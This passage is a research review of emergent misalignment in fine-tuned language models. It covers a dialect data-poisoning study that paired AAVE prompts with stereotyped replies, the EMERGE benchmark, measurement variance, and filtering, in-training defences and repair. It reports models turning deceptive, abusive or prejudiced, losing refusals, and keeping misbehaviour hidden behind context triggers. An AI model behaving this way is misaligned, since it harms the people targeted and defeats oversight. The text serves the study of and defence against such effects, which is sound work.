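ChatGPT-4o wrote the stereotyped replies, so it should also write the harmless ones, at about the same length. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B Llama on its own answers to Dolly's questions, it lost far less of its safety than when they fine-tuned it on Dolly's human-written answers, although both sets were harmless.

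Even then, the control data could itself change the model's behaviour. Bakman and colleagues showed that good answers can cause harm when a model carries them over to the wrong context. If the harmless replies did that, subtracting the control's score would understate the effect of the poison. Respectful replies to AAVE could also make the model respond more kindly to people who write in it than it did before, in which case subtracting would overstate the effect.

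### The EMERGE benchmark

EMERGE, a 2026 benchmark from Domingues and colleagues, is the most complete tool for these comparisons. It covers eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour. Two LLM judges from different companies score every answer, using a separate rubric for each behaviour.

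EMERGE removes every test item on a subject that appears in even one fine-tuning example. A request for malware, for example, does not count against a model fine-tuned on insecure code. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, the benchmark drops that behaviour for that dataset.

For each behaviour *b*, the score is the change from the original model as a share of the remaining headroom, meaning how much worse the model could still have become:

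$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}$$

Here *r*_b(*M*) is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r*_b(*M′*) is the rate afterwards. A rise from 10% to 28% is 18 of the 90 percentage points by which the rate could have risen, so it scores 0.2. Zero means no change, and a negative score means the rate of bad answers fell.

Headroom makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can make a modest change look large. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception, although its rate rose by only about 12 percentage points from a starting rate of about 70%.

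Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets, including insecure code, bad medical answers and wrong advice about cars, careers and law. They measured refusals and general capability separately. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, and its last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Overall shift | Abusive content | Discrimination | Deception | Refusals | Capability |
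|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.408 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.173 | 0.207 | 0.587 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.224 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.170 | 0.334 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
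| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The models differ widely, with no clear relation to size. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored zero because the fine-tuning had less effect on it, not because it is robust. Most of its layers have an unusual design, and the LoRA adapter left part of them untouched.

Capability loss explains little of the overall pattern. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability as Ministral but shifted less than half as far. Capability loss may still explain some of Ministral's very high score. Coherence also fell, by 23 percentage points in Ministral and 26.5 in Qwen3-8B. EMERGE scores only coherent answers, so its results for these two models are based on fewer answers, which may be unrepresentative.

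The matched controls barely changed on average, shifting by −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on harmful data. The one outlier was Ministral fine-tuned on secure code, at 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, which is a good argument for matching prompts exactly.

The controls became noticeably less deceptive (−0.114), while the harmful models became more deceptive (+0.429). About a fifth of the 0.543 gap between them therefore comes from the controls improving.

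### Does EMERGE separate refusal loss from a harmful disposition?

This evidence only partly separates the explanations. Many of the test items are harmful requests, and refusing them counts as good behaviour in the scores for abusive and dangerous content. A model that had only lost its refusals would therefore score badly on these items. Domingues and colleagues answer that the controls faced the same requests and hardly changed. The requests alone therefore don't cause the effect, but training on harmful answers could still have weakened refusals where training on harmless ones didn't.

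The refusal column is more helpful because it shows that both Gemma-3 models refused slightly more often after the harmful fine-tuning, yet still became more abusive. Refusal loss therefore seems unlikely to fully explain the increase in abuse, although an average over all the questions could hide a fall in refusals on the most hostile ones. The discrimination items are also informative because they don't ask for anything harmful. They describe an ambiguous situation involving two people, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to choose between them.

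Anyone applying EMERGE to the dialect study would have to adapt it. Its subject filter has categories such as health, law and sports, but none for race. All the items on abuse and discrimination fall under "other", which the filter never removes. Stereotypes of Black people would therefore count as emergent misalignment even if the model had been trained on them. A fair version would set aside the items about Black people and keep those about other groups. It would also need every item in both AAVE and standard English, or it would miss harm that depends on dialect.

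### Equal scores, different behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate, usually from the eight questions in the original work. Domingues and colleagues put those questions to all 104 of their harmful fine-tunes and compared the results with the eight-behaviour profiles. The single rate correlated well with the overall size of the shift (rank correlation 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

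Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart. Chance in the choice of test items would produce a difference of about 0.07. The large differences were most often in deception, followed by discrimination.

A model can also change while still scoring zero on the eight questions. The models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on them but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. So even if the poisoned dialect models gave harmless answers to those questions, they might still have become more prejudiced.

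### How much the measurement varies

Small scoring choices can change a misalignment rate substantially. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the alignment of one set of answers from a model trained on bad legal advice. The misalignment rate was 26.9% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, but 42.0% when scores of exactly 30 also counted, because the judge had given about 15% of the answers exactly 30.

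A judge that writes "30" has usually also given some probability to other numbers. Averaging over those probabilities avoids the pile-up:

$$s = \sum_t t \, p(t)$$

where *p*(*t*) is the probability of the score *t*. If the judge assigns 60% to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 20, the result is 26. With this method, the rate was 32.7% whichever way Gupta and colleagues treated the boundary.

The rate also depends on the judge. On the answers from the model with unpopular tastes, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini raised it from 3.7% to 8.0%. Rates from studies that used different judges therefore aren't comparable.

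Comparisons within a study are much more reliable. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, and the ranking of their eight models barely changed. Bakman and colleagues also found that the absolute rates depended on the threshold, but the differences between results before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern across models and tasks.

EMERGE's two judges agreed closely with each other (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but less well with a human annotator (about 0.6 each overall, and 0.51 and 0.59 for abusive content). The human-labelled answers included many deliberately difficult ones, so the agreement with the human isn't strictly comparable with the 0.80. Because two judges can agree and both be wrong, researchers who want to know whether a model uses slurs should read a good sample of its answers themselves.

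Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without making the answers much more toxic. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning the 1B Llama on Dolly made it fulfil more unsafe requests but changed the average toxicity of its answers to hateful requests much less. Toxicity clearly rose in Mistral-7B. A study that measured only toxicity could have missed the weaker refusals in the 1B Llama, which is one of the models in the dialect study.

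The same model can respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. The fine-tuned Llama refused to abuse Asian students on one attempt and produced a xenophobic tirade on another. The refusal scored 0.548 for toxicity and the tirade 0.654, so a classifier would barely have distinguished them.

Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their narrow confidence intervals reflect only chance in the choice of test items, not variation between training runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in two open models, but three more had a significant effect with only one of two random seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was 0.99 points in one run and 2.06 in the other.

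### Redesigning the dialect experiment

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour leads to, and why it behaves that way. Abbas and colleagues make a claim about why the slurs appeared, but they only have evidence of what the models did. Showing the cause requires an intervention, such as changing one ingredient of the training data at a time.

The results in this example are invented. Suppose researchers prepare four versions of a small chat model and give each the same 200 hostile requests. Harmful compliance is the share of requests for which the model produces the harmful content requested.

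| Version | Harmful compliance (invented) | Standard error | Contribution of the new ingredient | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2% | 1.0 | – | – |
| Dolly alone | 12% | 2.3 | 10 points | 5 to 15 |
| Dolly and AAVE prompts with harmless replies | 13% | 2.4 | 1 point | −5 to 7 |
| Dolly and AAVE prompts with stereotyped replies | 30% | 3.2 | 17 points | 9 to 25 |

The standard error measures how far a result is likely to stray by chance. For a rate *p* and *n* prompts, it is

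$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 200, this gives 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two versions combines both:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

For the last two versions, the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 3.2²), or about 4.0 points. The 95% range is about twice that on each side, so the stereotyped replies contribute 17 points, give or take 8. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, but every version gets the same requests, so comparing them request by request would usually narrow the range.

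A study that compared only the untouched and poisoned models would attribute the whole 28-point rise to the poison. In this example, ten of those points come from Dolly and about one comes from the AAVE prompts, though that effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The redesign shows how much of the rise the content of the poison must explain, and the stereotyped replies still have a large effect.

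The calculation assumes that the effects add up, but they may not, since Clarke and colleagues found that ordinary data can strengthen a poison. A fifth version, trained on the poison alone, would test this. The ranges also leave out the variation between training runs. When Fraser and colleagues changed only the seed, the 1B Llama's results varied by up to nine percentage points. That is large next to a contribution of 17, so the researchers should train each version perhaps five times and report the spread.

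### Splitting the result by dialect and topic

A 30% compliance rate doesn't show what kind of change the poison caused. Suppose the 200 requests fall into four groups of 50. Half of the requests ask for abuse of Black people and half for something unrelated, such as help with fraud, and half of each kind are written in AAVE. Suppose also that the matched control complies with 13% of the requests in each group. The table gives four invented patterns for the poisoned model, each averaging 30%.

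| Pattern | AAVE, about Black people | AAVE, unrelated | Standard English, about Black people | Standard English, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal loss | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Tied to dialect | 47% | 47% | 13% | 13% |
| Tied to topic | 47% | 13% | 47% | 13% |
| Needs both | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

To measure the effect of dialect, one subtracts the control's rate in each dialect and compares what is left:

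$$D = (P_{\text{AAVE}} - C_{\text{AAVE}}) - (P_{\text{std}} - C_{\text{std}})$$

where *P* is the poisoned model's rate and *C* the control's. General refusal loss gives *D* = 0. The pattern tied to dialect gives (47 − 13) − (13 − 13) = 34 points. So does the pattern that needs both, because its two AAVE groups also average 47%. Only the split by topic tells these two apart.

With 100 requests in each dialect, the 95% range is 34 points, give or take about 15, so the experiment would easily detect an effect that large. Real results are likely to be less clear. If the poisoned model complied with 35% of the AAVE requests and 25% of the others, *D* would be 10 points, give or take 16, and the researchers couldn't tell whether dialect mattered. Four times as many requests would halve the margin to about 8 points.

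To help explain a dialect effect, researchers could fine-tune another version of the model on the same stereotyped replies, paired with standard-English prompts. If dialect is only a trigger, this version's replies should be most harmful when the prompts are in standard English. If they are still most harmful for AAVE prompts, the model's existing bias against the dialect is probably contributing.

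These requests all ask for harm, so the researchers can't use them to detect a harmful disposition. They would also need neutral questions in both dialects, including some about other groups, and a test of general ability before and after training. They should count slurs separately from compliance, since a model can comply with a hostile request without using a slur.

### What twenty refusals can show

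Abbas and colleagues report that the clean models refused every hostile prompt, but not how many prompts they tried. Suppose it was 20. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, one sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

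A model that refuses 20 out of 20 requests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%. In the invented example, the model trained on Dolly alone complied with 12% of hostile requests, so it would have about an 8% chance of refusing all 20. With 200 refusals out of 200, the upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

Repeated attempts distort the comparison in the other direction. If a model complies 12% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of complying at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. That is slightly higher than the poisoned model's hypothetical rate of 30% with one attempt per prompt. The researchers should therefore give every version the same number of attempts and fix that number before they see any answers.

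## What filtering and repair show about the cause

People who fine-tune a model for practical use rarely have time for such experiments. They filter the training data beforehand, and if the model misbehaves afterwards, they try to repair it with more training. How well each step works depends on what went wrong, so the results are also evidence about the cause.

### What a filter can remove

Removing slurs from a fine-tuning set stops the model from copying them from that set. This filtering would have changed nothing in the dialect study if the poisoned examples really contained no slurs. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model also cannot filter its pretraining data, where the model most likely learned the words.

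Filtering works well when the content itself is dangerous and the model can't easily get it elsewhere. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained models from scratch. The models' accuracy relative to chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, models with filtered pretraining data still did noticeably worse on a test of hazardous biology after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant papers. But a slur is a single word, which a model could probably relearn from a handful of examples.

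If harmless training data weakens refusal, filtering out harmful examples cannot prevent the weakening. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) trained models to reason about maths or code. Some then generated reasoning that the user meant well, which led them to fulfil harmful requests. Measuring refusals before and after training would detect this change.

If a model learns a disposition from harmful examples, a filter has to identify those examples by their meaning, and it may have to catch nearly all of them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 28.5% of the time. Epifano then either deleted some of the bad examples or replaced their answers with correct ones, keeping the number of training steps the same.

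| Bad examples treated | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The good answers added by correction must themselves have helped. Correcting bad examples also leaves a smaller share of bad advice than deleting the same number, because the corrected examples stay in the data, but this can't fully explain the difference. Deleting half of the bad examples left bad advice as 33% of the data, and correcting a quarter left it as 37.5%, yet the model trained on the corrected data was clearly better aligned.

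In another condition, Epifano reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept their advice. Misalignment stayed at 29.6%, while correcting the same answers brought it down to 24.8%. Three training runs per condition are too few to be conclusive, but the comparison suggests that misalignment depended on the advice rather than its exact wording.

A failed filter may have missed the examples that mattered, so its failure doesn't show that the data only brought out something the model already had. Rosser and Lee raised the possibility that the model already had the behaviour in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a forum post from July 2026. They filtered fine-tuning data to remove habits such as bold formatting and presenting both sides of an argument, and this had very little effect on most of the habits. However, a commenter on the post reported a quick replication in which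 removing bold text from the right examples did help. According to Epifano, the same filtering methods also removed the emergent misalignment produced by a mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat.

### Defences during training

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not know which data is harmful. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, therefore compared defences that work without that knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and tried five approaches:

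- A KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original model's.
- LDIFS, which penalises changes in the activations instead.
- Persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards.
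- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary instructions with good answers, here 5% extra data.

They also tried choosing the interleaved examples more carefully. For each candidate answer, they measured the average negative log-probability per token, ℓ, under the aligned model and under models they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets, and computed

$$s = \frac{\ell_{\text{misaligned}} - \ell_{\text{aligned}}}{\ell_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

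where ε is a small constant that stops very predictable answers from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. High scorers are answers that a misaligned model finds unlikely. Many of them were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the final version left refusals out.

These are averages over the four datasets. The third column counts bad answers on the subject of the training data. These answers represent whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so a good defence does not change that number.

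| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Bad answers on the training subject | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, selected, no refusals | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

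Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, inoculation worked much better, cutting average misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, but the model also learned less about the subject it was being trained on.

Some defences also impaired learning on harmless tasks. On algebra problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, the undefended model answered 30–38% correctly after training, but the model with the KL penalty never got above 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on school maths, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with persona steering at the strength used in the main tests, accuracy fell to 38%.

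With selected interleaving, the model kept giving bad advice on its training subject but showed almost no misalignment elsewhere. The added examples contained no refusals, so the defence didn't work by re-teaching the model to refuse. But Kaczér and colleagues tested the model only on innocent questions, so their results don't show whether interleaving preserves refusals of hostile requests, the behaviour that failed in the dialect study.

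The dialect study in effect used interleaving too, since Dolly made up at least 95% of its training data. Yet so much Dolly didn't prevent the slurs, even though 5% of ordinary data can nearly eliminate broad misalignment. One possible reason is that people wrote Dolly's answers. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad medical advice and added human answers from forums on subjects such as bicycles and home improvement, misalignment was 26.3%, about the same as with deletion alone. With a language model's rewrites of those answers instead, it was 21.8%. Another possible reason is that Dolly has few hostile prompts.

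### Repair with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. (Their summary table lists 200 examples.) Training it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to its original level after 180 steps.

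A model can't learn from a couple of hundred coding exercises, starting from scratch, that it shouldn't recommend hiring a hitman. This suggests that the insecure code had only masked its alignment, a conclusion that is very likely right, though limited. Even without any repair, Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model misbehaved in only a fifth of its answers, so its alignment had not been wiped out.

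Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why recovery is fast. Leaving out the sums over prompts and word positions, the change in a model's alignment score *S* in one training step is

$$\Delta S \propto p\,(1-p)\,(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the answer being generated will turn out aligned, *F*_drive is the pull of the new data, and *F*_rebound is the model's resistance to moving further from where it started. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16 for a model that is 80% aligned and about 0.001 for one that is 0.1% aligned, so, other things being equal, a partly misaligned model is much easier to move than a thoroughly misaligned one.

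The theory also predicts that earlier alignment training has a lasting effect, so the same kind of data changes the model more the second time. In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment, Huang and colleagues found that models realigned faster than they had first aligned. This is better evidence of masking than fast repair alone, because it compares the repair with the original training.

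How quickly a model realigns can be misleading on its own. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, realigned within 40 good examples and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Matching the lengths removed most of the apparent rapid realignment, and the repaired model could then be misaligned again.

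Epifano's repair experiment matched answer lengths, at least approximately. After 107 further training steps, the misaligned medical model's rate of misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4% with corrected answers to the poisoned prompts, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical prompts, and 14.9% with general chat. So repair isn't only an effect of length, and good medical advice reduced misalignment more than general chat did. But general chat still removed about half of the misalignment, although it corrected none of the bad advice.

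### Does repair remove the harm or cover it?

The harmful tendency may survive the repair, just as the old alignment may have survived the harmful training. The model would then learn to behave well on prompts like those in the new examples, and on most test questions, but could still behave harmfully elsewhere. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of this when the model they repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one they repaired with secure code. They suggest that repair in the original subject may reverse the harmful training, while repair in another subject mainly suppresses its spread.

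*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues) tests this more directly. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then, to repair it, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The repaired model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 0.1% of the time. When the prompts resembled the original training data, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. Before the repair, prompts that evoked the coding context had raised the rate to 65%, so the chat training seems to have removed most of the hidden misalignment as well as the misalignment that the standard questions detected.

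The evidence that harmless data hides misalignment rather than removing it is much stronger when that data is mixed in from the start. On the standard questions, GPT-4o models trained on such mixtures gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even with 90% insecure code. When the prompts resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. The misbehaviour was not confined to code.

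The same paper qualifies the result of Betley and colleagues' control, in which users asked for insecure code for a good reason. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data appeared aligned on the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompts resembled their training prompts. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%.

Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing a general tendency the model learns from tendencies tied to particular contexts. Interventions can remove the general tendency while leaving much of the context-specific ones. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found the same weakness in interleaving, the defence that had done best in the earlier comparison. With 20% generic good examples added, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 1.9–5.6% of standard questions, depending on the dataset, but to 18.9–58.2% when a reminder of the training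 subject came before the question.

They think that the model learned a false correlation. In the training data, the subject appears only with bad answers, and generic good examples never contradict this. So they took sentences about the user's situation from the training prompts and added them to copies of the generic examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. With the same amount of data, the rate after a reminder fell to 2.6–12.8%. Copies without the added sentences didn't help. Copies with sentences from everyday conversations brought the rate down to 6.0–22.3%, perhaps because the model learned to respond to the request and not to the text around it.

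In the dialect study, the equivalent remedy would be to add training examples that pair AAVE prompts with ordinary, respectful answers. If these examples prevented the slurs but the same number of standard-English examples did not, that would be good evidence of an association tied to dialect.

### What a repair test can establish

A successful repair shows that the model can still behave well and needs only a small change to do so. It is weak evidence of what caused the misbehaviour, because almost any good data seems to work. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models with data from 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (such as giving advice or summarising). The misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, yet good data from most of the combinations brought it close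 to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

A failed repair is also ambiguous evidence about the cause, because whether repair works may depend on the fine-tuning method as well as on what the model learned. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), further safety training reduced unsafe answers by similar amounts in models misaligned with LoRA and three other fine-tuning methods, but it sometimes made models misaligned with two further methods less safe.

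Researchers could learn more by comparing three repairs of the same poisoned dialect model. They could train one copy on refusals of hostile requests about unrelated subjects, another on respectful answers to AAVE prompts, and a third on ordinary standard-English chat. They would then test all three with hostile requests and neutral questions in both dialects. If training on refusals stopped the slurs but the model still gave contemptuous answers to neutral questions, the loss of refusals could not be the whole explanation. If the slurs disappeared only in standard English, the repair would have left a trigger in place.

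Researchers could test whether a repair removed the harmful tendency or only hid it by training the repaired model on the poisoned data again. They would compare it with a model that had received the same repair data but was being trained on the poisoned data for the first time. If the previously poisoned model produced slurs after fewer training steps, it must have retained some effect of the earlier poisoning. The test would not show whether that effect was an association with the dialect, a weaker tendency to refuse, or a more general tendency to express contempt.
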